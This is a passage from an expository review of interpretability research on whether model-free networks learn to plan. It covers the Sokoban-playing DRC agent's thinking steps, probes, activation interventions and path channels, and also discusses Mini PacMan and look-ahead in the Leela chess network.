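The gap between the DRC and the ResNet is wider on harder levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the experiment with a DRC(3,3) of 1.29 million parameters and released the trained network. (Guez and colleagues had listed about two million, but later confirmed that the two networks were similar in size and that some of their printed counts were typos.) After two billion steps of training on the ordinary levels, the new DRC solved 76.6% of medium levels and a ResNet solved 59.4%.

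Guez and colleagues chose the medium levels by training a small DRC, wiping its memory before every step, and keeping the levels it failed to solve in ten attempts. Medium levels are therefore hard for a network that keeps no memory between moves, and a network with memory should have an advantage on them whether or not it plans.

Guez and colleagues also tested DRC agents on levels with more boxes. DRC(3,3) had trained only on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by 3.5%, to a little over 90%, on levels with seven. The drop was 18.5% for DRC(1,1), which has a single layer and a single tick, and 34% for the imagination-augmented agent in an earlier test. DRC(3,3)'s small drop rules out anything like memorized box arrangements. It is weaker evidence of planning, because rules for handling one box at a time would also work with seven, as long as the boxes rarely got in each other's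 way.

### Learning from fewer levels

For the second criterion, Guez and colleagues limited the number of training levels. With 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5% worse on new levels than on its training levels, while DRC(1,1) did 33.5% worse. The larger network also overfitted less when they trained both networks to imitate an expert instead of learning from reward.

A planner should show only a small gap between its performance on training levels and on new ones, since a procedure that works on one level should work on the next. But Guez and colleagues point out that large networks often generalize better than small ones in supervised learning too, where planning is not a likely explanation. Fast learning isn't clear evidence of planning either. On a simpler task, finding a route through a 32-by-32 grid with obstacles, a value iteration network, which has a planner built in, had reached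 80% after a million steps, when DRC(3,3) was at 30%. After ten million steps the DRC was ahead, at 99% to 97%. Since the network with the built-in planner learned faster at first, if the DRC's fast learning in Sokoban came from planning, the DRC first had to learn to plan.

### Time to think

In the third and most informative test, Guez and colleagues made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board does not change during these thinking steps, so the network receives the same image each time, and any difference in its later play must come from changes in its memory. Each thinking step adds nine layers of computation.

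Extra thinking time raised the share of solved levels by about 5% across five DRC networks tested on the same 5,000 medium levels. It did not help a plain LSTM. Taufeeque and colleagues found nearly the same effect, with six thinking steps adding 4.7% and sixteen adding slightly less. The separately trained DRC in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also played better with extra time.

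Taufeeque and colleagues tested saved copies of their network from different points in training. Most of the benefit of extra thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million of the two billion training steps. After that, the benefit kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. They suggest that the network learned better heuristics for the medium levels and so needed less thinking. A simpler possible explanation is that a stronger agent solves more medium levels without the extra steps, so fewer remain for those steps to help with.

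The levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. In many of them, an obvious early push makes the level unsolvable. In one, the agent without thinking steps pushes a box towards its target and blocks the way for another box. With thinking steps, it delivers the boxes in an order that leaves room for both. On the levels that the agent solved only with six thinking steps, the agent without them put its first box on a target about four steps too early on average. That first box usually arrived after more than six moves, so the thinking steps did more than prevent a hasty first move.

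More thinking time did not always help. On some levels the agent took a longer route after thinking, and it solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more.

### Pacing

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box and returns to where it was. These cycles may give the network time to compute, even though each step in Taufeeque and colleagues' version carries a penalty of 0.1, a tenth of the reward for putting a box on a target.

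Several observations fit this explanation. On medium levels, most cycles began in the first five steps, when a mistake does the most harm. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these cycles. The researchers also replaced cycles by making the agent stand still for the same number of steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps, the length of a typical solution.

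So a cycle and a pause have much the same effect on later play, but that doesn't show that training favoured cycles *because* they give the network time. An agent might cycle simply because its memory has not yet settled on a route, and this would also stop once the memory settled. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, and the agent took three steps along one, then turned round and took the other, gaining nothing from the extra steps.

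They argue that training would have removed the DRC's cycles if those cycles did much harm, since the ResNet almost never paces. But a network without memory that returns to the same position is likely to repeat the same moves and get stuck, so cycles harm a ResNet far more than a DRC. The comparison shows that training can remove severely harmful cycles, but not whether it tolerates or encourages mild ones.

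### Boards larger than any in training

A planning procedure should keep working when the board grows. The DRC could not process a larger board, because the small network at its end has a fixed input size that fits only a ten-by-ten board. The convolutional layers have no such limit, since they apply the same weights at every square.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that four channels in the last layer, one for each direction, already indicated the next move. They replaced the final network with a formula that summarizes those signals over the whole board, using three weights and one bias per direction. The formula's action matched the original network's 83% of the time. They then tested the altered agent on human-made levels from an online collection, many with more than four boxes.

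It solved 59 of 480 levels that were larger than ten squares in both dimensions, and 180 of 482 that were no larger than ten in either. It did best on levels made for children and solved none in several of the harder collections, which the researchers also found difficult. It needed 128 thinking steps to solve one large level. It achieved the 12% success rate on large boards even though the network had never trained on anything beyond ten by ten and the replacement formula discarded some of what the original could do.

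In one family of levels, the agent must push boxes through a series of zigzag lanes. Adding lanes makes these levels longer but not conceptually harder. The agent solved them up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 onwards. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced such failures to signals in the network that fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying some of the recurrent weights by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. The agent's procedure was apparently sound, but training had tuned the strength of its signals for small boards.

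### Against a dedicated search

Guez and colleagues also compared the DRC with a program that certainly searches, using DRC(9,1), which has nine different layers and one tick. It learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) but ended up better when both trained on medium levels, at 94% against 91.5%. This counts slightly against the idea that the DRC is good because it repeats the same weights, although DRC(9,1) still carries its memory from move to move.

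DRC(9,1) solved 80% of the hard levels in under 48 minutes. Levin Tree Search, which explores possible move sequences in an order set by a policy, solved 94% in ten hours, more than twelve times as long. Its policy came from a DRC(1,1), so the comparison is between a large network alone and a small network with search.

The hard set consists of levels that a well-trained DRC(3,3) had failed in ten attempts, so 80% is impressive for a network of the same family. But that result does not show that the network searches. *Interpreting Emergent Planning* cites a comparison in which DRC agents outperformed MuZero at Sokoban, even though MuZero searches before every move. A high score is therefore a poor test for search, since an agent that may not search can beat one that does.

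### Heuristics that improve with time

The thinking-time result seems harder to explain without planning, but a heuristic can also take many passes to compute. Suppose a straight wall runs between two corners, with no gap and no target along it. A box against that wall can never leave it, so the agent should never push a box there. A network could find these squares with a local rule that marks each corner, extends each mark one square along the wall per layer, and rules out every square that both marks reach.

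An agent with this heuristic would benefit from extra time, most of all before the first push, and the benefit would level off once the marks had finished spreading. The agent would also make fewer hasty pushes. Yet it would never form or compare sequences of actions. A network that combined many such rules could produce much the same curves as the DRC.

Extra computation can also help on puzzles that don't require search. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies that apply one small recurrent block several times before each action. One task was Lights Out, where pressing a switch also flips its neighbours and the player has to reach a target pattern. With ten repetitions, the policy solved 72% of training tasks on a four-by-five grid, while a ResNet with several times as many parameters solved almost none. But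 the order of presses doesn't matter in Lights Out, and simple algebra gives the solution, so a network could improve with every repetition without searching through move sequences.

In a box-moving task, Ghugare and colleagues also measured how much an agent gained from temporarily using five repetitions instead of one. The gain peaked in the first half of the episode. One would expect this early peak, like the DRC's early pacing, from any useful computation when the first decisions are the hardest.

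One version of the heuristic objection holds that thinking steps merely turn the DRC into a deeper feedforward network. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) compared Sokoban agents that carry their memory between moves with otherwise similar agents that do not, using about the same computation per move. The agents with memory did better at every computation budget and reached their best performance with only two to four layers. At the largest budget, the others were still improving with depth at sixteen layers. The agents with memory were thus spreading their work over several moves. This fits a plan that develops as the agent walks, but it also fits a list of forbidden squares, which stays valid from one move to the next.

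Taufeeque and colleagues offer what they call weak evidence against explaining the DRC's play by heuristics that depend on how far information can spread. The ResNet can combine information from a wider area in a single pass than the DRC's convolutions can, yet it plays worse. They say they cannot rule out heuristics computed over many steps.

Another of their results suggests that the DRC does not search the way A* does. A* is a standard search algorithm that examines positions one by one, and it has to examine far more of them on some levels than on others. The number of thinking steps the DRC needed showed no clear relation to the number of positions A* examined. The DRC could still be running a different search or using a better guide. It also makes mistakes that a search over complete solutions would catch, such as repeatedly trying to put two boxes on the same target in one level.

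### What behaviour leaves open

Suppose three networks play Sokoban equally well. The first marks squares where a box would get stuck and otherwise pushes boxes towards the nearest target. The second draws a single route for each box and repairs it where it hits an obstacle. The third draws several routes, estimates how good each one is and follows the best. All three would improve with thinking time, and all three might pace back and forth. With enough training, they could have the same success rate on new levels.

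Taufeeque and colleagues would say that the second network has a plan but does not search, since they reserve "search" for an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Only the third network clearly meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. More elaborate tests might separate the three, for example levels in which the only mistake to avoid is a conflict between two routes that would each work alone. But a richer set of heuristics could always produce the right answers on whatever levels the experimenter included. The difference between the networks is whether their activations contain routes, and whether anything in them compares one route with another.

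## What the Sokoban network computes

Two groups of researchers have looked inside DRC networks for routes and for anything that compares them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues used small classifiers to read plans from the network's memory, then altered the memory to see whether the agent would follow a different plan. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the weights of a similar network and worked out much of how it builds a plan.

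Both networks are DRC(3,3) agents trained with model-free methods. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels. They left out the outer ring of walls, so their boards are eight squares by eight. Their network receives the type of each square (wall, box, empty target and so on) instead of an image. Taufeeque and colleagues used the network they had released in 2024, which was trained on images for two billion steps.

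### Three conditions and two concepts

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. A network that only marks the squares where a box would get stuck forms no plans. One that computes routes but ignores them when it acts would fail the last condition.

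To look for plans, the researchers had to guess what form they would take. What happens on a Sokoban square depends only on the squares around it, so they guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, using two concepts:

- The agent approach direction is the side from which the player will next step onto the square.
- The box push direction is the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square.

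Both concepts have a fifth value, "never", for squares where the event won't happen again in the episode. Suppose a box must move two squares right to reach its target. The box's current square and the next one both have the push direction "right", and the target has "never". After the first push, the box's old square also changes to "never", unless another box will pass through it later.

These labels depend on the agent's later moves, so nobody can fill them in until the episode is over. A network that contains them at the start therefore contains a prediction of its own behaviour many moves ahead.

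### Reading the plan with probes

A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. For each class $k$ it computes a score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the list of 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square and $w_k$ is a list of 32 weights. The highest score wins. With five classes, the probe has only 160 weights and sees nothing of the rest of the board, so it can't work out a solution to the level by itself. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. For a baseline, they trained probes of the same kind on the raw description of the square.

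Accuracy would be a misleading measure here. On about nine squares in ten no box will ever move again, so a probe that always answered "never" would be right 90% of the time. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the squares labelled "up" really are "up") with recall (how many of the real "up" squares the probe found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

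Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the five classes, so each rare direction counts as much as the common class "never". For box pushes, the probe on the second layer scored about 0.93, compared with 0.25 for the baseline. For the player's steps, the probe on the third layer scored about 0.85, compared with 0.23 for the baseline.

A probe that also took the eight neighbouring squares as input scored much higher than the single-square probe on the raw board (0.52 for box pushes), but only slightly higher on the network's activations (0.95). The network therefore stores most of what it computes about a square at that square's own position.

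The network's plan is more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves such as "left, left, up, right". Bush and colleagues used the same method to rule out such a list. They trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. The probes received a whole layer at once, which took 10,240 weights, but they beat their baseline only slightly.

### Routes that grow from both ends

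Applying the probe to every square produces that map, which usually shows connected arrows leading from boxes to targets. It also contains mistakes, more in the player's path than in the boxes' routes. Most of these mistakes disappear within a few moves.

Bush and colleagues drew the map after successive ticks on levels designed to make the plans easy to see. Some chains of arrows grew from boxes towards targets, while others grew from targets back towards boxes, and several could grow during the same tick. When two chains met, they formed a complete route. This resembles bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at the same time. Sokoban suits this method unusually well because boxes and targets are obvious places to begin.

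The maps also changed when a route was bad. In one level, the map after one tick showed a box taking the shortest route to its target, down a corridor. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the player could not have got around it to push it sideways at the far end. Over the following ticks, a longer route replaced this one. In another level, the arrows led two boxes to the same target for the first three ticks. One of them could reach no other target, and by the fifth tick the arrows led the other box to a different one.

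The network handled some situations that never occurred in training. When the researchers added a wall partway through an episode, the network replaced the blocked route with a new one. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it switched to the shortcut in three of five examples and kept its old plan in the other two. It also formed routes on boards with no player, though it sometimes lost them later.

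The researchers picked all of these examples, which are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans. In a more systematic test, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five thinking steps in 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after each of the 15 ticks. The macro F1 score rose over those ticks for both concepts. This score compares the probes' map with what the agent later did, right or wrong, so the rise shows the plan settling towards the agent's eventual choice. Only the extra levels that agents solve when given time to think show that the choice itself improves.

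Another test used levels with a corridor that has a target at its entrance, a box next to that target, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto the near target permanently blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two steps at length 10, and three at length 14.

A heuristic that spreads from square to square would show the same dependence on length. But in the 14-square levels, the probes showed a path for the player growing backwards from the far box over several thinking steps. Once the path reached the entrance, the plan for the near box changed from pushing it onto the target to pushing it out of the way.

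### Redirecting the agent

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. To check this, Bush and colleagues wrote plans into the network. They took the probe's weights for a class and added them to the activations at a chosen square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

This raises the probe's score for class $k$ there. If the network uses the same representation, it should behave as if that class were part of its plan.

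The researchers designed 25 levels of each of two types, then rotated and reflected them to make 200 of each. In the first type, the player can take a short or a long route to the boxes. In the second, the player can push one box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route. They also added the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route until the player or the box had gone past. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar size.

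| Layer | Player redirected: probe | Player redirected: random | Box redirected: probe | Box redirected: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, presumably because disturbing the activations along the short route is sometimes enough to stop the agent from taking it. Their results varied a lot, with a standard deviation above 30 percentage points for the player's path. The evidence is strongest for the third layer and weakest for boxes in the first layer, where the probe's advantage was only about 25 points.

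These interventions make the agent play worse. Bush and colleagues also tried to make it play better, using a further set of 200 corridor levels. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. In one version of the experiment, they added only the information that the player would step onto the entrance square and into the corridor. The agent then solved levels that it otherwise failed.

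This is the most convincing of the interventions because the added vector concerns where the player will walk, yet the agent changed what it did with the box beside the entrance, just as it does when it has had time to extend the path by itself. In the second layer, adding the vector for the player's step worked well, while adding the one for the box's push did no better than adding random vectors. In the third layer, the vector for the box's push was more effective. The researchers suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans in the second layer or between the second and the third.

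They also tested copies of the network saved after every million training steps, up to 50 million. The copies from which the probes could read good plans also gained the most from five thinking steps on medium levels. This is weak evidence by itself, because nearly everything about a network improves early in training. But it fits the intervention results, which also connect these representations to the agent's ability to use extra time.

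### Path channels

Probes can locate a plan, but they don't explain how the network makes it. For that, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the network's channels one at a time. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer stores per square, taken over the whole board, so it forms a grid of values with the same layout as the level. The three layers have 96 channels in all, and the researchers sorted them by hand:

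| Group | Channels | What a high value on a square indicates | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | The player will leave this square in the channel's direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of several directions | |
| Grid next action | 4 | The player is here and will move this way next | 98.9% |
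| Pooled next action | 4 | The next move, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly a target, sometimes a box or the player | |
| No label | 21 | Unclear | |

Taufeeque and colleagues call the first three groups path channels, 59 in total. The intervention score is the share of 10,000 recorded moves on which the researchers could make the agent take a different action of their choosing by editing the channels according to their labels. Agent-movement channels scored low partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't limit the test to those moves. The probes from their 2024 study scored 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player, so the channels give more control over the plan than those probes did.

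Some path channels are short-term and cover roughly the next ten moves. Others are long-term and cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Over these horizons, the channels predict box movements very well. More than 95% of the time, a channel has a higher value on a square that a box will leave in the channel's direction than on a square where this won't happen.

The network needs both short-term and long-term channels because a square can be part of two routes. Suppose one box will pass through a square going right, and later another will pass through it going down. The short-term channel for "right" is active on that square and suppresses the short-term channel for "down". The later move is stored in a long-term channel. After the first box has gone right, the suppression ends and "down" moves into the short-term channel.

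To test whether the path channels store the plan, the researchers erased the older memory of one group of channels at a time, replacing its values with those it would have if the network had started with an empty memory at the previous observation. Erasing it in the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, and erasing it in the other 37 channels lowered the rate by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased it in 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the rate by 41.3%. Long-term information is therefore mostly in the path channels, though the others carry some of it.

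### Extending a path and pruning it

The network builds its plan with kernels, small filters that it applies at every square. Kernels in the encoder detect boxes, targets and the player, and start short stretches of path next to them. Kernels between the path channels extend these stretches.

A straight extension kernel for "right" passes part of a square's value to the square on its right. In effect, a box pushed right from one square arrives on the next and by default keeps going. A matching kernel works backwards from the target. Turn kernels pass a value from one direction's channel to another's, so a path going right can continue down. Their weights are smaller, so paths run straight until something stops them. This is the same kind of local rule as value iteration in the five-square corridor, where the filter for an action contained the model of what that action does.

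Walls, targets and neighbouring boxes stop a path by adding negative values to the path channels. At a dead end, the extension kernels also pass these negative values back along the path, just as they pass positive values.

This can change the plan, as in the following example with invented numbers. A box can go right or down. The "right" path has values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 on three squares, starting with the box's own, and then hits a wall, where the value is −2. "Down" has a value of 0.8 on the box's square. Suppose that at each update every square adds any negative value from the square ahead of it. The third square falls to −1.2 at the first update, the second square to −0.3 at the second, and the box's own square to 0.7 at the third. That is below the 0.8 for "down", so the plan changes to "down".

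The network chooses between directions by mutual suppression, which Taufeeque and colleagues call winner-takes-all. On each square, every short-term channel lowers the values of the channels for the other directions, so a channel with a slightly higher value soon suppresses the others completely. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

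The winner-takes-all pattern in the weights behind this choice was in place after about 19 million of the two billion training steps, during the period when most of the benefit of thinking steps appeared. Four more networks trained from different random starting points also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most of them showed a clear winner-takes-all pattern.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced the pruning in a level of 20 by 20 squares. A path growing back from the target reached a junction and continued straight up, because straight extension is stronger. It met a wall, turned, and met another wall by the 17th tick. Negative values then travelled back towards the junction, the other branch took over, and by the 29th tick it had joined the path coming from the box. When the researchers made the values at the last wall positive, the plan ran through that wall.

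They repeated this experiment on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive saved the plan in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels also have other uses, including competition between directions.

### From the first tick to a move

In the level with two equally good routes, a box can go down and then right, or right and then down. By the second tick, the encoder's kernels have started both routes by activating squares near the box and near the target. The extension kernels lengthen the routes over the following ticks. On the box's own square, "down" and "right" are about equally strong, but the "down" channel reinforces itself slightly more and has suppressed "right" by the sixth tick.

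The agent-movement channels copy the box's route, shifted by one square, because the player has to stand above a box to push it down. They also have their own extension kernels, which draw a path from the player to that position.

The network then picks one move from this map. The four grid-next-action channels combine the path channels with a signal for the player's position, so only the arrow under the player remains. This arrow is clear by the second tick of each step. The pooled-next-action channels take the highest value on the board and copy it to every square. The small network at the end turns these channels into action probabilities.

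After the move, the next image shows the player or the box in a new place. The encoder's kernels add a value there with the opposite sign to the plan's, deleting the arrow the agent has just followed. The rest of the map stays in memory, so the network doesn't have to plan from scratch.

### How this differs from textbook search

The DRC plans a separate route for each box, and the routes affect one another only through the activations on the squares. A textbook search through Sokoban would instead store complete positions, each recording where the player and every box would be after a certain sequence of moves. One such position might have box A already moved and box B not. The DRC doesn't store these positions, so it can work with a small grid of memory even though a single level can have millions of them.

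Each layer also keeps its own version of the plan, with its own strengths. A kernel can move information only one square at a time, so repeating the plan in three layers lets a path grow several squares per move. In the 20-by-20 level, paths grew seven to ten squares from the box and the target within the first four moves.

The DRC differs most from AlphaZero and MuZero in how it chooses a route. AlphaZero and MuZero estimate how good the outcome of each line of play would be, whereas in the DRC the strongest arrows win, and they may win before any route is complete. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by planting two partial routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each ending two squares short of the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one, whose signal was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route ended three squares short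 instead, the network kept the shorter one.

Training penalized every step, so a planner that compared total reward would have taken the shorter route both times. The agent does normally take short routes, because paths grow from the ends at a steady pace and a short one connects sooner. Of the three imagined networks that play equally well, the DRC is closest to the one that draws a route for each box and repairs it where it hits an obstacle, but the DRC also has some competition between alternatives.

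This may also explain why the number of thinking steps the DRC needs has no clear relation to the number of positions A* examines. A* spends time on every wrong path that looks promising, while the DRC extends all its paths at once, so the number of steps it needs depends more on how long the paths are.

### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their reverse-engineering of the network as partial. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and comes back to the first, which reduces walking. They don't explain how or when the network switches between boxes. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan the network follows for no apparent reason. Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets rather than in every direction, but only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of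 each other.

The account also explains little about how the boxes' routes constrain each other. Bush and colleagues saw plans change when two boxes were heading for the same target, or when a route required the player to stand somewhere it couldn't reach. The straight and turn kernels don't explain either change, because they describe how a box gets from one square to the next, not whether the player can get behind it.

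### How strongly to put it

In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that the evidence "highly suggests" an online search algorithm, with their caveat about multi-step heuristics. Their 2025 preprint went further. Its full title includes the phrase "a transition model and value function", and its abstract compares the network's mechanisms to the components of classic bidirectional search.

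The version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 is more cautious. In its abstract, Taufeeque and colleagues call the kernels "part of a learned transition model" and the whole a "planning-like algorithm". The title and abstract no longer mention a value function. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues use the phrase "sort of a value function". They also call the network a mesa-optimizer, which is a separate claim.

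The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The kernels encode how each push changes position, which is only part of Sokoban's rules. The activations act partly like a value function, since they determine which route survives and pass negative signals back from dead ends. But a value function estimates future reward, and the activations can favour a 13-square route over a 7-square one, so they approximate future reward roughly at best.

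Doubt about whether the network plans or relies on heuristics has shrunk since 2024, because the network clearly forms routes, abandons some and acts on the rest. Some doubt remains because Taufeeque and colleagues call the channels they could not label "heuristics", and these appear to matter more on difficult levels, where planning should be most useful.

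## Learned planning in other model-free networks

The DRC that plays Sokoban is unusually well suited to planning. It has separate memory for each square of the warehouse, it computes for three ticks before each move, and it was trained on a puzzle where one bad push can make a level unsolvable. If learned planning required all of these features, it would be of limited interest. In the appendices of *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues changed these features and repeated some or all of their probes and interventions.

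### Other shapes of DRC

DRC(9,1) has nine layers and one tick per move, which makes it close to an ordinary recurrent network. DRC(1,9) has a single layer that runs nine times per move. Like DRC(3,3), both apply nine layers of computation before each move. After 100 million training steps, DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% of new levels, and five thinking steps let it solve another 5.3% of medium levels. DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of new levels and gained only 0.8% from thinking steps.

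The probes could decode the player's future steps and the boxes' future pushes from both networks. In DRC(9,1), the plan appears only in the deeper layers (6 to 8 for the boxes, 8 and 9 for the player). The plan becomes more accurate with each thinking step, but DRC(9,1) needs more moves than DRC(3,3) to complete it. Extra ticks therefore seem to speed up planning without being necessary for it.

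Interventions could redirect both networks, though in DRC(9,1) Bush and colleagues had to multiply the probe's vectors by four. Boxes in that network followed the altered plan much more often when the researchers edited layer 6 than when they edited layer 8, even though the probes decoded the boxes' plan slightly better from layer 8. The researchers suspect that the network computes the boxes' routes in layer 6 and that later layers compute how the player should carry out those routes. If so, the layer where a plan is easiest to decode is not necessarily the layer where changing it has the most effect.

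### A network without memory

The ResNet has 24 blocks of two convolutions each and no memory, so it has to form any plan from scratch in a single pass before each move. Bush and colleagues trained it for 250 million steps. The probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth layer and those for the player's steps until about the sixteenth, and each then got worse. The researchers' explanation is that the network first computes how the boxes should move and then what that means for the player.

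In two of the four levels examined over the first ten layers, the network's map of box routes showed a successful plan by the tenth layer. In one of these two levels, the early layers sent two boxes to the same target, and later layers sent one of them elsewhere, much as the DRC does over several ticks. Interventions also steered the ResNet, most successfully in its first layer.

This is weaker evidence of planning than the DRC results. Probes usually improve with depth in any network that gradually combines information from a wider area. Each ResNet block also has its own weights, so nothing forces the network to repeat a procedure. Adding thinking steps can't test for planning either, because a network without memory gives the same output every time it sees the same board. Still, a network with no recurrence represents where the boxes will go, and editing that representation changes where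 they go.

### A different game

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps on Mini PacMan, a small version of the arcade game, using random mazes of 13 by 13 squares. The player eats food while ghosts chase it, and can eat the ghosts for 20 turns after eating a power pill.

The concept that worked for the player in Sokoban, the direction from which it will next step onto each square, did not work here. After some experimenting, the researchers found that a probe could predict which squares the player would leave within the next 16 steps. A probe given only one square's activations predicted the direction of those moves poorly, while one also given the neighbouring squares' activations did much better. The network may store only which squares the player will visit, or it may spread the directions over several squares.

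When drawn on the maze, the probe's predictions form connected paths that often lead to a power pill or to a ghost the player can eat. The agent seems to plan as far as one of these goals rather than to the end of the episode. That would make sense because the ghosts keep moving, so a long route soon goes out of date.

But the researchers did not intervene on these paths, so there is no evidence that the agent acts on them. They also settled on the 16-step concept after their first choice failed, which makes a chance fit more likely. They call the results very preliminary and leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

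### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied its policy network without the search. The network still reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess with one forward pass per position. It is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million weights and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

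This network learned by imitating games in which an earlier Leela network chose its moves with the help of search, which uses the rules of chess, rather than by model-free reinforcement learning. Studying it therefore tests whether a policy can learn to do for itself the planning that search did in its training games.

To find positions where rules of thumb would fail, the researchers started from 900,000 puzzles with a single winning line. They discarded those that a smaller Leela network could solve, and those that the full network could not. About 22,500 remained. In a typical one, the player gives up a piece, the opponent takes it, and the player's next move wins. (Each side's turn counts as one move here, so the winning blow is the third move.)

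They then changed each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the winning move worked less well. They ran the network on both versions, copied one square's activations in one layer from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much less likely the network became to play the right move. Copying the square where the third move lands, in layer 10, had an average effect that would cut a 50% chance of the right move to 13%. For the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role, the chance would fall only to about 37%. So the network's choice of first move depends heavily on a square that matters only two moves later.

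The researchers also found that in layer 12, one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries this information from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, was enough to cut a 50% chance of the right move to 18% or less. A simple probe identified the third move's square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

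Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they tested only one line of play per position. Their sample of puzzles is also skewed. In 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, and the effects are weaker in the other 17%.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether a chess network compares alternative lines of play. Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves, each leading to a different line. Disturbing the network's activations at the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to begin the other, as one would expect if it weighed the two lines against each other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and faint traces of the seventh. But the effects depended strongly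 on the pattern of squares involved, and the attention head that mattered most for one pattern mattered little for others. Cruz could not rule out that the network was using sophisticated pattern matching.

### When the look-ahead loses

A network may find the right move by looking ahead and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela would choose at each layer if the later layers were skipped. In 8,648 hard puzzles, nearly half of which end in checkmate, the winning move was the top choice at some middle layer but not in the final output.

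The network still looked ahead in the puzzles it failed to solve. Probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles it solved. The late layers had shifted towards safe moves, but 87% of the failed puzzles required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them.

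The researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on these same puzzles, and on average it gave 93% of its visits to the winning move. This suggests that training did not teach the network to play safe in these positions. The network's preference for safety presumably helped in ordinary games and carried over to positions where it was wrong.

Bush and colleagues require that plans influence what an agent does. Leela's look-ahead meets that requirement even in these puzzles, since blocking it makes the right move even less likely. But everything else the network has learned also affects its choice of move, and can outweigh the look-ahead. Finding a planner inside a network is therefore not enough to predict how the network will act.

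### What a general agent must contain

Richens and colleagues proved that a good enough general agent must contain a model of its environment, whatever the agent's architecture or training. The theorem's conditions are fairly strict. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed rules, the agent must see the current state in full, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must also do well at every goal with up to a certain number of subgoals, although the proof uses only a small subset of these goals.

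The proof generalizes the sticky-door example, in which an agent's choices between "at most six" and "more than six" successes revealed the door's success rate. An optimal agent switches from one version of the goal to the other at the median number of successes, which differs by at most one from the number of attempts times the unknown probability. Near the median, the two versions are almost equally likely to succeed, so an imperfect agent may switch early or late, and its choices give a less precise estimate.

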